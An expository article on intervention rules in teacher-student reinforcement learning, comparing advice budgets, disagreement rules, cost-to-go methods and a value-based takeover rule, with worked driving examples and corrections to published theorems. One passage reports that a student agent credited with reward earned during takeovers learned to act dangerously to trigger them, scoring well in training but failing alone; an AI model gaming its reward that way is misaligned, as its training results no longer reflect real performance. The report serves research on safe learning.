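# When to Override a Learner: Value-Based Intervention Rules and the Teacher-Student Framework

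## Sharing control between a learner and a helper

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This is a poor way to learn when mistakes have serious consequences. One remedy is to let a second, already capable program take control for some of the steps. Researchers call this arrangement the teacher-student framework. The teacher is a fixed helper, the student is the program in training, and an intervention rule determines which one acts at each step.

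Driving lessons are the usual illustration. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from a student with a learner's permit who drives while an instructor sits alongside, ready to take over in risky situations. Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry. The student is about to overtake, but the instructor would stay behind. Only one of these actions can be executed, so at every step the rule returns 1 (execute the teacher's action) or 0 (execute the student's). *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same scene to show why the answer is not obvious. Staying behind is the cautious choice, but if the teacher takes over every time the student tries to pass, the car never overtakes anything and the student never gets experience of overtaking well. A software copilot that shares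 the controls with a human pilot faces a similar decision.

### Where the framework came from

Xue and colleagues credit the idea to *Teacher-Student Framework* (Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng, 2014). Zimmer and colleagues credit the set-up to Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor. In that set-up, a teacher that has already learned the task watches a beginner and may suggest an action in at most *n* states. The teacher cannot inspect or alter anything inside the student, and the two need to share only a set of actions. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) extended the set-up with new measures of when advice matters most and further tests in the game StarCraft.

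Zimmer and colleagues treated teaching as a reinforcement learning problem. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) summarises their method. At each step, the teacher decides whether to give advice based on the student's state, the action the student intends, the remaining advice budget and the number of the training episode. The teacher's reward is a modified version of the student's, with a bonus when the student reaches the goal quickly. The method beat Torrey and Taylor's hand-written heuristics on Mountain Car, a standard test problem, but Zimmer and colleagues tested it only on that task and tailored the teacher's reward to it.

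Advice has the same effect as takeover if the student always follows it, as Fachantidis and colleagues assume. Peng and colleagues dropped the advice budget, and their teacher monitors every step and takes control directly instead of suggesting actions.

Such a teacher should prevent harm during training, speed up learning, and leave the student room to explore, but these goals conflict. A teacher that acts all the time prevents harm very well but leaves the student no room to explore. Taylor and colleagues warned that too much advice could also hinder a student that differs a lot from its teacher. In a more recent design, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the teacher steps in early to reduce harmful exploration, and its influence shrinks as the student improves.

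### The basic quantities

A *state* is a description of the situation at one step, such as "20 metres behind a lorry, outer lane free". An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, which in this example is either follow or overtake. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, the student overtakes with probability 0.7 and follows with probability 0.3, while the more cautious teacher overtakes with probability 0.25 and follows with probability 0.75.

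The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, such as 1 when the car makes good progress and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a *discount* factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, so three good steps followed by nothing give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here and 100 at γ = 0.99, the value Xue and colleagues use in their experiments. 1/(1−γ) is also a rough count of how many future steps matter.

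Three more quantities do most of the work in what follows. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions:

- The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* if policy π acts from then on. Let the teacher's action values behind the lorry be 8 for overtaking and 6 for following.
- The *state value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if π also picks the first action. For the teacher, 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5.
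- The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Overtaking has an advantage of 8 − 6.5 = +1.5, and following has −0.5.

A policy's advantages always average to zero when weighted by its own action probabilities. Here, 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. The teacher in this example is imperfect because it usually follows, even though overtaking has a higher value under its own policy.

Each of these values is specific to one policy. The teacher's value of 8 for overtaking is the expected return if the teacher drives from the next moment on. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that this seldom happens, because a student usually goes back to its own policy after the help ends.

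Finally, $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from the start of a run, that is, its state value averaged over the possible starting states.

### Who is driving during training

Neither policy drives alone. Write $\pi_t$ for the teacher, $\pi_s$ for the student, and $\mathcal{T}(s)$ for the intervention rule. The *behaviour policy* that moves the car is the mixture

$$\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases} \pi_t(a|s) & \text{if } \mathcal{T}(s)=1,\\ \pi_s(a|s) & \text{if } \mathcal{T}(s)=0. \end{cases}$$

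This is a switch rather than a blend, so in any given state the action comes entirely from one policy or the other. Peng and colleagues decide when to switch based on the particular action the student proposes. Suppose their rule rejects any action to which the teacher gives a probability below 0.3. Behind the lorry, the student proposes overtaking 70% of the time. The rule rejects this, and the teacher then chooses afresh, overtaking with probability 0.25. The car therefore overtakes with probability 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, less often than under either policy alone.

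How much does the teacher intervene? There are two reasonable ways to count, and they can give very different answers. The *intervention rate* p is the share of steps on which the teacher acts, with later steps discounted. The *weighted rate* β counts the same steps but weights each by how far apart the two policies are there. For the distance, Xue and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, written $\|\pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_s(\cdot|s)\|_1$. Behind the lorry it is |0.25 − 0.7| + |0.75 − 0.3| = 0.9. It runs from 0, when the policies are identical, to 2, when they have no action in common. In symbols,

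$$p = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\big[\mathcal{T}(s)\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\big[\mathcal{T}(s)\,\|\pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_s(\cdot|s)\|_1\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\,\|\pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_s(\cdot|s)\|_1},$$

where $d_b$ is the discounted share of time the mixture spends in each state.

For example, the mixture might visit twenty states equally often, with the teacher taking over in only one. If the policies have nothing in common in that state (distance 2) and nearly agree in the other nineteen (distance 0.1 each), then p is 1/20, or 5%, while β is 2/3.9, or about 51%. A teacher that steps in exactly where the student differs most from it will have a β far above its p.

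The same distinction appears in the training of language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to it, and some methods let the teacher write part of the text. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) splits the resulting deviation from the student's own behaviour into the amount of teacher text and the gap between the two models on that text. The share of teacher tokens alone was an inadequate measure of the deviation. The deviation also rose fastest at low levels of teacher control, so even a little control caused a substantial deviation.

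### Why taking over has a price

The student trains on the states that the mixture reaches, but when it later drives alone, it may reach quite different ones. If the instructor always brakes before the car gets too close to the lorry, the student has no experience of that situation.

Xue and colleagues put a ceiling on this mismatch. Let $d_s$ be the discounted distribution of states the student would visit alone. Their Theorem 3.2 states that

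$$\|d_b - d_s\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\,\|\pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_s(\cdot|s)\|_1 .$$

The proof begins with the fact that the state distributions of any two policies differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times the average distance between the policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) derives this bound in full. Both policies act in the same environment, so a difference in behaviour at one step can shift the next state's distribution by no more than the size of that difference. The shift carries forward through all later steps, whose discounted weights sum to 1/(1−γ). The bound has an extra factor of γ because both policies start from the same state.

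Now apply this to the mixture and the student. Since $\mathcal{T}$ is always 1 or 0, their difference in any state fits on one line:

$$\mathcal{T}\pi_t + (1-\mathcal{T})\pi_s - \pi_s = \mathcal{T}(\pi_t-\pi_s),$$

which is zero wherever the student is in control. So the only disagreement that enters the bound is disagreement on the teacher's steps, and by the definition of β this equals β times the average disagreement overall.

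With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. Suppose the average policy difference is 0.2, the distance between a 60/40 choice and a 50/50 one. The bound is then 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99 at β = 0.05, and 19.8 at β = 1. Two probability distributions can never be more than 2 apart on this measure, so a bound of 19.8 is uninformative.

The bound is informative only when β times the average difference is below 2/99, or about 0.02. In the twenty-state example, the product is 0.1 and the bound is 9.9, which is vacuous even though the teacher acts on only 5% of steps. Xue and colleagues set their thresholds to keep the average intervention rate, p, below 5% in order to limit the policy discrepancy, but the theorem uses β instead.

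A companion result in their appendix gives an even looser bound on the difference in return between the mixture and the student alone. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is β/(1−γ)² times the average policy difference. For the favourable case above, that gives 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 100, the entire range of possible returns at γ = 0.99. These theorems are good evidence that less weighted intervention leaves less room for mismatch, but poor evidence about how much mismatch to expect.

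The size of the effect has to be measured by experiment. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the extreme case, in which the learner controls none of the actions. They paired two copies of the same learning algorithm on 57 Atari games. The active copy chose every action, and the passive copy trained on exactly the same batches of data in the same order. The passive copy generally failed to learn to play well, even though the active copy had learned to do so from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two copies preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

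In a second version, the experimenters copied a trained agent, froze the original, and went on training the copy on the original's play. The copy started out as good as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to neural networks misjudging the value of actions that are rare in the data. An agent that acts for itself can try such an action, find that it is bad, and correct its estimate. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. A student under light supervision is much better placed than the passive copy because most of its data come from its own actions, but each takeover moves it somewhat closer to the copy's situation.

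*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies pure imitation, where the learner sees no rewards and tries only to match an expert. It cites a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and others that learning from the expert's recorded runs does as well as querying the expert along the learner's own path, provided the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. When it cannot, interaction helps. In the paper's experiments, a method that combined interaction with value estimates had its largest lead when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. So how much a student loses by training on someone else's states probably depends a good deal on how well it could copy the teacher. This is only partly reassuring for the teacher-student framework, where the student is often meant to surpass the teacher.

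Importance sampling can also correct for part of the mismatch. It weights each sample by the student's probability of producing it, divided by the probability under the policy that did produce it. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this to language-model agents whose training treats tokens written by the teacher as if the student had written them.

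Peng and colleagues found that a student can also come to depend on its teacher's takeovers. If the student gets credit for the reward earned while the teacher drives, it can learn to behave dangerously so that the teacher takes over. It then scores well in training but fails when it drives alone. To prevent this, they limit the number of takeovers per episode, using a penalty that adjusts automatically during training.

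The other drawback is lost exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows that a student trained under its safety override can fall short of the best policy by up to 2/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger the override, plus the learning algorithm's error. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, a 10% chance of triggering it allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100.

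### Comparing the returns of two policies

What does a takeover do to the return? The main tool here is an identity called the performance difference lemma. Schulman and colleagues take it from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford, and Viano and colleagues trace it back to Ronald Howard in 1960. In words: the return of one policy minus the return of another equals the discounted sum of the second policy's advantages along the first policy's path. In symbols, with *k* counting steps,

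$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k A^{\pi'}(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

This follows from adding up the discounted advantages. The advantage at step *k* is, on average, the reward plus γ times the next state's value, minus the current state's value. In the sum, each later state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the starting state's value remains, with a minus sign, so the sum equals the return of π minus the value of π′ from the same start.

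Suppose the car follows a fixed path on which the teacher's advantages are +1.5, 0 and −1 for the first three steps and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the return on this path exceeds the teacher's expected return by 1.5 − 0.81 = 0.69. An action the teacher rates as bad lowers the return by the size of its discounted advantage, and a good action elsewhere on the path can make up for that loss.

The unassisted student can also serve as the point of comparison, as in *UOPD* (2026). In this method for language-model agents, the teacher replaces the student's action when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. The paper's first theorem expresses the gain from intervening as a sum over takeovers. Each term compares the teacher's action with the student's proposed action in a situation that the assisted run reaches.

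For choosing an intervention rule, the more useful comparison is between the mixture and the teacher. On every step where the teacher acts, its advantages average to zero, so those steps drop out:

$$J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(1-\mathcal{T}(s_k))\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}Q^{\pi_t}(s_k,a) - V^{\pi_t}(s_k)\big)\Big].$$

Unlike the bounds above, this equation is exact, but it applies to the assisted drive, not to the student's later drive alone. The mixture gains or loses relative to the teacher only on the steps where the student is in control. Value-based intervention therefore limits the total loss by leaving the student in control only where the bracketed term is not too negative.

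## Earlier rules: important states and disagreement with the teacher

Earlier intervention rules used simpler signals, such as how much is at stake in a state or how far the student departs from what the teacher would do. They did not directly compare the expected returns of the student's and teacher's actions.

### Spending a limited budget of advice

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied when a teacher with a budget of *n* pieces of advice should give them. They wanted methods that might one day work with human students, whose patience is limited. Their baseline, *early advising*, gives advice in each of the first *n* states, when the student knows least.

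*Importance advising* saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters. It measures this by the spread of the teacher's action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi_t}(s,a).$$

If every action has the same value, I(s) is 0 and advice is pointless. Behind the lorry, I(s) is 8 − 6 = 2. The teacher advises whenever I(s) reaches a threshold *t*. At *t* = 0, this rule is the same as early advising.

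Some of that advice is still wasted, because the student may already be about to take the right action. *Mistake correcting* avoids this by having the student announce each action in advance. In *predictive advising*, the teacher instead predicts the action with a classifier, which it retrains after every episode on the student's latest behaviour.

| Rule | When the teacher advises (while budget remains) | What it needs to know about the student |
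|---|---|---|
| Early advising | Always | Current state |
| Importance advising | I(s) ≥ *t* | Current state |
| Mistake correcting | I(s) ≥ *t* and the announced action differs from the teacher's | Current state and intended action |
| Predictive advising | I(s) ≥ *t* and the predicted action differs from the teacher's | Current state and past behaviour |

Torrey and Taylor's main test was Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. The teacher had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half the steps in one well-played game. Some students had 16 simple features describing the maze, which allow an average of about 2,600 points per game. Others had 7 carefully engineered features, which allow about 3,800.

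When teacher and student shared the same features and learning algorithm, mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which did slightly better than early advising. For the 7-feature students, early advising was statistically no better than no advice. These comparisons somewhat favour the rules with a threshold, since Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of *t* for each teacher and reported the best.

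How well predictive advising worked depended on how accurate its predictions were. It matched mistake correcting for 16-feature students with similar teachers, where the classifier was right 79% of the time. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, accuracy fell to 61% and the method did slightly worse than importance advising. On Mountain Car, which has three actions, accuracy was around 50%, and predictive advising was statistically indistinguishable from early advising in three of the four pairings.

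A teacher does not always gain by waiting for important states. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses early advising as its baseline because that method performs very well with deep networks and small budgets. Good samples at the start give the network steadier value estimates to learn from.

### Learning when to advise

A threshold needs retuning for every student. It can also drain the budget on moderately important states before the student reaches more important ones. Zimmer and colleagues' answer was to let the teacher learn when to advise. Fachantidis and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, *Q-Teaching*, in which the teacher learns a second set of action values for just two actions, advising and staying silent. Silence earns nothing. Advising earns

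$$r_T = Q^{\pi_t}(s,a^*) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,\hat a),$$

where $a^*$ is the teacher's best action. In one variant, $\hat a$ is the action the student announced. In the other it is the worst available action, so the reward equals I(s) and the student need not announce anything.

Fachantidis and colleagues compared the methods on Pac-Man by the student's average score over 1,000 training episodes. A 16-feature student averaged 1,485 points without advice, 1,910 with early advising, 2,027 with importance advising, 2,086 with mistake correcting and 2,145 with Zimmer's method. With 7-feature students, however, mistake correcting with a tuned threshold scored 3,430, significantly more than every learned method. The best learned method scored 3,235, and students without advice scored 3,080.

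Zimmer's teacher had to watch all 1,000 episodes of a student's training to complete one training episode of its own, while Q-Teaching needed between 18 and 42 episodes. Learning when to advise mainly reduced hand-tuning, and the gains in student performance were inconsistent.

The Q-Teaching variant that uses the student's announced action comes close to value-based intervention. Its reward is the value the teacher expects to save by replacing that action, which equals the value gap if the teacher always picks its best action. But Q-Teaching uses this reward to train the teacher instead of comparing it with a threshold. The variant did worse than expected, which Fachantidis and colleagues attribute mainly to the reward changing as the student learns.

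*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) dropped the fixed roles of teacher and student. It studied teams whose members all learn at once, so no member is reliably the expert. Each agent asks for advice in states it finds unfamiliar and gives advice in states it knows well. To measure familiarity, an agent trains one network to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights. The prediction error shrinks in states the agent has trained on often.

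### Taking over on disagreement

Budgets make sense when help is scarce. A teacher that can watch every step needs another reason to intervene, and disagreement with the student is an obvious one.

This approach grew out of imitation learning. A learner that trains only on recorded demonstrations (*behavioural cloning*) makes small errors, drifts into states the expert never visited, and has no example to follow there. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, collects the expert's actions in states that the learner reaches. At each step, it executes either the expert's action or the learner's, using a weighted random choice.

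The coin toss is a poor fit for human experts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that a driver whose steering only sometimes reaches the wheels perceives a lag and may start to overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the human decides when the car has entered an unsafe state, takes over, and keeps control until it is safe again. In the notation used here, $\mathcal{T}(s)=1$ whenever *s* lies outside a "permitted set", which exists only in the human's judgement. After an initial round of behavioural cloning, the learner adds new training examples only from the stretches when the human is driving.

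Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate where the learner is unreliable. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs vary. The algorithm records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In a simulated task of weaving between parked cars, the trained policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started with doubt below the threshold as when it started with doubt above it. Kelly and colleagues used this threshold only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching for future work.

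On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated learner had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for firm statistical conclusions. They also say the method is unsuitable where the human cannot spot danger and react quickly.

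Newer systems often let the robot request the takeover. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when the ensemble disagrees or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies takeover timing as a key influence on the quality of the expert's corrections and on how much the policy improves.

Peng and colleagues automated the decision in Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). Their teacher is a trained policy that can report the probability it gives to any action. If the student proposes action $a_s$, the rule is

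$$\mathcal{T} = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \pi_t(a_s|s) < \kappa,$$

where κ is a fixed confidence level. The case for safety is easiest to see with a finite set of actions. Suppose that in every state the teacher has at most a 1% chance of choosing an unsafe action. It cannot then give 5% probability to any single unsafe action, so at κ = 0.05 the rule blocks all of them, and the only remaining risk comes from the teacher's own choices. With continuous steering, the threshold applies to a probability density and the argument is weaker. Peng and colleagues' general bound on training failures contains a term that grows with 1/(1−γ)².

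EGPO worked well with a strong teacher. In a driving simulator with 50 unseen test scenes, the student driving on its own reached its destination 85% of the time, compared with 86% for the teacher and 66% for DAgger. The student had fewer crashes per episode than the teacher, 0.56 against 1.26. When Peng and colleagues replaced the disagreement rule with one that took over near other vehicles or the road's edge, the success rate fell to 57%. Raising κ above 0.05 also hurt performance, which they attribute to the loss of free exploration.

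When Peng and colleagues set the environment's reward to zero, the student could learn only from the takeovers and the teacher's demonstrations, but it still succeeded 79% of the time. A student that learns this much from its teacher is likely to pick up the teacher's faults too.

### Cost-to-go: an early use of values

Counting disagreements treats every error as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014) describe an extreme case in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. A learner trying to minimize disagreements while driving along a cliff could steer off it, because from then on the expert just goes straight and is easy to imitate.

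Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, therefore trains on the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total future cost if the learner takes a given action and the expert acts from then on. This is an action value with cost in place of reward. In each run, the learner acts until a random time and tries one action, then the expert finishes the task and the algorithm records the cost. The learner trains to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, but these values don't affect when the expert takes over.

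This method does not strictly require an optimal expert, although Xue and colleagues list it among those that assume one. Ross and Bagnell assume a good expert and a learner capable of similarly good policies. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, allow the expert to be any policy, even the learner's own starting policy, and show that the learner can end up better than the expert. An optimal expert's cost-to-go is the lowest cost anyone could achieve after that action, but a mediocre expert's is only what that expert would achieve, so minimising it amounts to roughly one round of improvement on the expert.

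Even that improvement is not guaranteed at every stage. The standard guarantee covers only the best policy produced during training, and Cheng and Boots construct a two-step problem in which successive policies get steadily worse.

An expert can also be too skilled for a learner to imitate safely. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the expert's cost-to-go is lower there. A learner trained on that cost-to-go will choose the short road even if it can't drive as well, and will eventually go off a cliff.

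### How tightly disagreement ties the mixture to the teacher

Xue and colleagues argue that a disagreement rule limits the mixture to roughly the teacher's level. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a close relative of EGPO's rule:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{action}}(s)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[\log \pi_s(a|s)\big] < \varepsilon_a .$$

EGPO checks the probability of the student's action under the teacher's policy, whereas this version checks the average log-probability of the teacher's actions under the student's policy. Neither uses I(s) or the action values. The subscript in $\varepsilon_a$ distinguishes this threshold from the value threshold ε. Xue and colleagues describe $\varepsilon_a$ as positive, but with finitely many actions it has to be negative, because a log-probability is then never above zero and a positive threshold would give every step to the teacher.

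The two versions can give different results. Suppose the teacher always follows the lorry, while the student follows with probability 0.4 and overtakes otherwise. The average log-probability is log 0.4, or −0.92. At $\varepsilon_a=-1$, the student therefore stays in control and often overtakes, whereas EGPO would block every attempt.

As printed in the appendix, the theorem is

$$\big|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{H-\varepsilon_a},$$

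where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and *H* is the teacher's average *entropy*. Entropy measures how random a policy is and equals $-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[\log\pi_t(a|s)]$ in a given state. It is 0 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.69 for an even choice between two.

The proof starts from the same bound as the earlier comparison of the mixture with the student alone: returns differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance between the policies. The mixture differs from the teacher only where the student acts. Next, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. What remains is to bound that divergence:

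$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\pi_t(a|s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\pi_s(a|s)\big].$$

The first term is minus the entropy. Where the student is in control, the second expectation is at least $\varepsilon_a$, so the divergence is at most $-\mathcal{H}(\pi_t(\cdot|s))-\varepsilon_a$. The paper gives the entropy a plus sign at this step.

There is a second slip in the factor in front. The bound on the divergence holds only in states where the student acts, but the proof applies it to all states after taking out the factor 1−β. Restricting it to the student's states gives 1−p instead:

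$$\big|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{-H_s-\varepsilon_a},$$

with $H_s$ the teacher's average entropy over the states where the student acts. In the earlier twenty-state example, β was about 51% and p was 5%, so the printed factor would be 0.49 where the proof supports 0.95.

With finitely many actions, entropy is never negative, so the wrong sign by itself only loosens the limit. With continuous controls, entropy can be negative, so the printed expression can be too small or even the square root of a negative number.

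The sign also matters for choosing a teacher. Xue and colleagues remark that a more random teacher allows a larger difference in returns, because its actions overlap more with the student's and it intervenes less. At a fixed threshold, the corrected formula implies the opposite. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has an average log-probability of exactly −*H*. If the teacher chooses evenly among four actions, that is −1.39, so at $\varepsilon_a=-1$ the rule takes control away from the student. If the teacher always picks the same action, the student keeps control as long as it gives that action a probability of at least 0.37.

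The original remark fits EGPO's rule better, at least when κ is low. At κ = 0.05, the evenly random teacher would accept all four actions, while the deterministic one would accept only its own chosen action. Xue and colleagues also found that EGPO intervened heavily with a less random teacher.

Neither correction removes the theorem's factor of 1/(1−γ)². One power of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps on which the policies can differ, and the other from the most that a single action can change the return. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is uninformative once the average distance between mixture and teacher reaches 0.01, which is the distance between a 50/50 choice and a 50.5/49.5 one. Any student with real freedom will differ from its teacher by more than that, so the upper limit is too high to constrain the return and the lower limit is too low to offer any protection.

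The theorem also concerns the mixture during training, whereas the worry about weak teachers is mostly about how the student performs afterwards. The evidence that weak teachers hold students back is therefore mainly experimental. Peng and colleagues trained EGPO students with teachers that succeeded only 60% or 30% of the time, and found that students with better teachers earned higher returns and trained more safely. They suspect that an immature teacher intervenes chaotically and confuses the student's exploration, which is different from saying that the teacher's performance caps the student's. Xue and colleagues' later comparisons, which included importance advising, also suggest that weak teachers hold students back.

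### When the teacher is mediocre

Importance advising compares the best action with the worst, even if the student would never choose the worst. Suppose the teacher values three actions at 8, 7.9 and −50. The spread is 58, so the state looks critical, and mistake correcting would override a student that chose the second action, even though the first is worth only 0.1 more. If the teacher's estimates are even slightly wrong, the student's choice may have been better.

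Disagreement rules have no measure of value, so they cannot tell whether the learner's action is better or worse than the teacher's. If the teacher gives overtaking a very low probability, EGPO blocks it whether it would end in a crash or a faster journey. Human gating leaves the decision to the driver, who may judge better than such a rule. But HG-DAgger has no reward signal and trains only on the human's actions, so the learner cannot discover from its data that its own choice was better.

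The best performer is not necessarily the best teacher. Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man agents and had each advise a range of students every fourth step. The lowest-scoring player (2,493 points, against 3,634 for the best) improved every student and taught almost as well as the best of the six teachers. In a further test with 30 teachers, students tended to score higher when their teacher's own scores were more consistent, though the correlation was modest (−0.3 between the teacher's relative variability and the student's score). Consistency probably matters because occasional advice must be good whatever the student does next.

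A budget limits the damage a weak teacher can do. Torrey and Taylor had 16-feature Pac-Man teachers advise 7-feature students, whose potential was much higher. Mistake correcting and predictive advising still sped up learning, and the students went on to outperform their teachers. These teachers did best when they used up their advice quickly, before the students surpassed them. EGPO's teacher has no budget, so a student that improves by departing from its teacher's habits will trigger more takeovers as it gets better.

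## The value-based rule and what it guarantees

The rule that Xue and colleagues propose lets the student depart from the teacher's habits as long as the departure costs little. It subtracts the teacher's action value for the student's move from the teacher's state value. The difference is the *value gap*, and the teacher takes over when it exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{value}}(s)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad V^{\pi_t}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon .$$

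Xue and colleagues explain on their project page that ε controls the teacher's tolerance for risk. Because ε has the same units as the reward, the same threshold can be strict in one task and lax in another. The gap is negative when the student's move is better, by the teacher's own values, than what the teacher would usually do. Since ε is positive, the student always keeps control in that case.

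The guarantees assume that the teacher's values are exact, whereas in practice a network has to estimate them.

### Three rules in the same driving state

Suppose the car is again behind the slow lorry, but can now also swerve off the road. The teacher's action values are 5 for following, 7 for overtaking and −20 for swerving. This teacher always follows, so its state value is 5. The thresholds come from the driving experiments. Xue and colleagues used 2.8 for importance advising and ε = 1.2 for the value rule, and the threshold for EGPO is κ = 0.05.

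| Rule | What the rule checks | Student proposes overtaking | Student proposes swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Spread of action values: 7 − (−20) = 27 | Teacher takes over | Teacher takes over |
| Disagreement (EGPO) | Teacher's probability for the proposed action: 0 for both | Teacher takes over | Teacher takes over |
| Value | Value gap: 5 − 7 = −2 for overtaking, 5 − (−20) = 25 for swerving | Student acts | Teacher takes over |

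All three rules stop the swerve, but only the value rule lets the student overtake. Under the importance rule, the teacher would take over even if the student proposed to follow.

Xue and colleagues tested another form of importance advising. Continuous steering has no finite list of actions to compare, so they drew ten actions from the teacher's policy and measured the spread among those. A teacher that always follows would produce ten identical actions and a spread of 0, so the rule would never take over in this state, even to stop a swerve.

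The value rule also doesn't intervene over differences between actions of nearly equal value. Viano and colleagues point out that an expert's behaviour can include arbitrary choices between equally valuable actions, and that a learner which imitates the expert's full behaviour has to reproduce those choices. Driving slightly left or right of the lane's centre is probably one of them. A disagreement rule can intervene over such a difference even though the value gap is close to zero.

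The formula averages over everything the student might do in the state, so a good action can offset a dangerous one. Suppose the student overtakes 90% of the time and swerves 10% of the time. The average action value is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3, so the gap is only 0.7 and the student keeps control, even though the car leaves the road one time in ten. At ε = 1.2, the rule allows a swerving probability of almost 12%. A version that checks the particular action the student proposes, as EGPO does, would let the student overtake and block every swerve.

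### A lower limit on the mixture's return

Theorem 3.4 of Xue and colleagues limits how far the mixture's return can fall below the teacher's. With *g*(*s*) for the value gap, the earlier equation for the mixture's return relative to the teacher's becomes

$$J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(1-\mathcal{T}(s_k))\,g(s_k)\Big].$$

The rule leaves the student in control only where *g* is at most ε. Replacing *g* with ε on those steps can therefore only make the right-hand side smaller. What remains is ε times the discounted number of student steps. All steps together have a discounted weight of 1/(1−γ), and the student's share of them is 1−p, so

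$$J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same argument applies to the version that checks each proposed action. When that version rejects a proposal, the teacher chooses afresh, and the advantages of the teacher's choices still average to zero.

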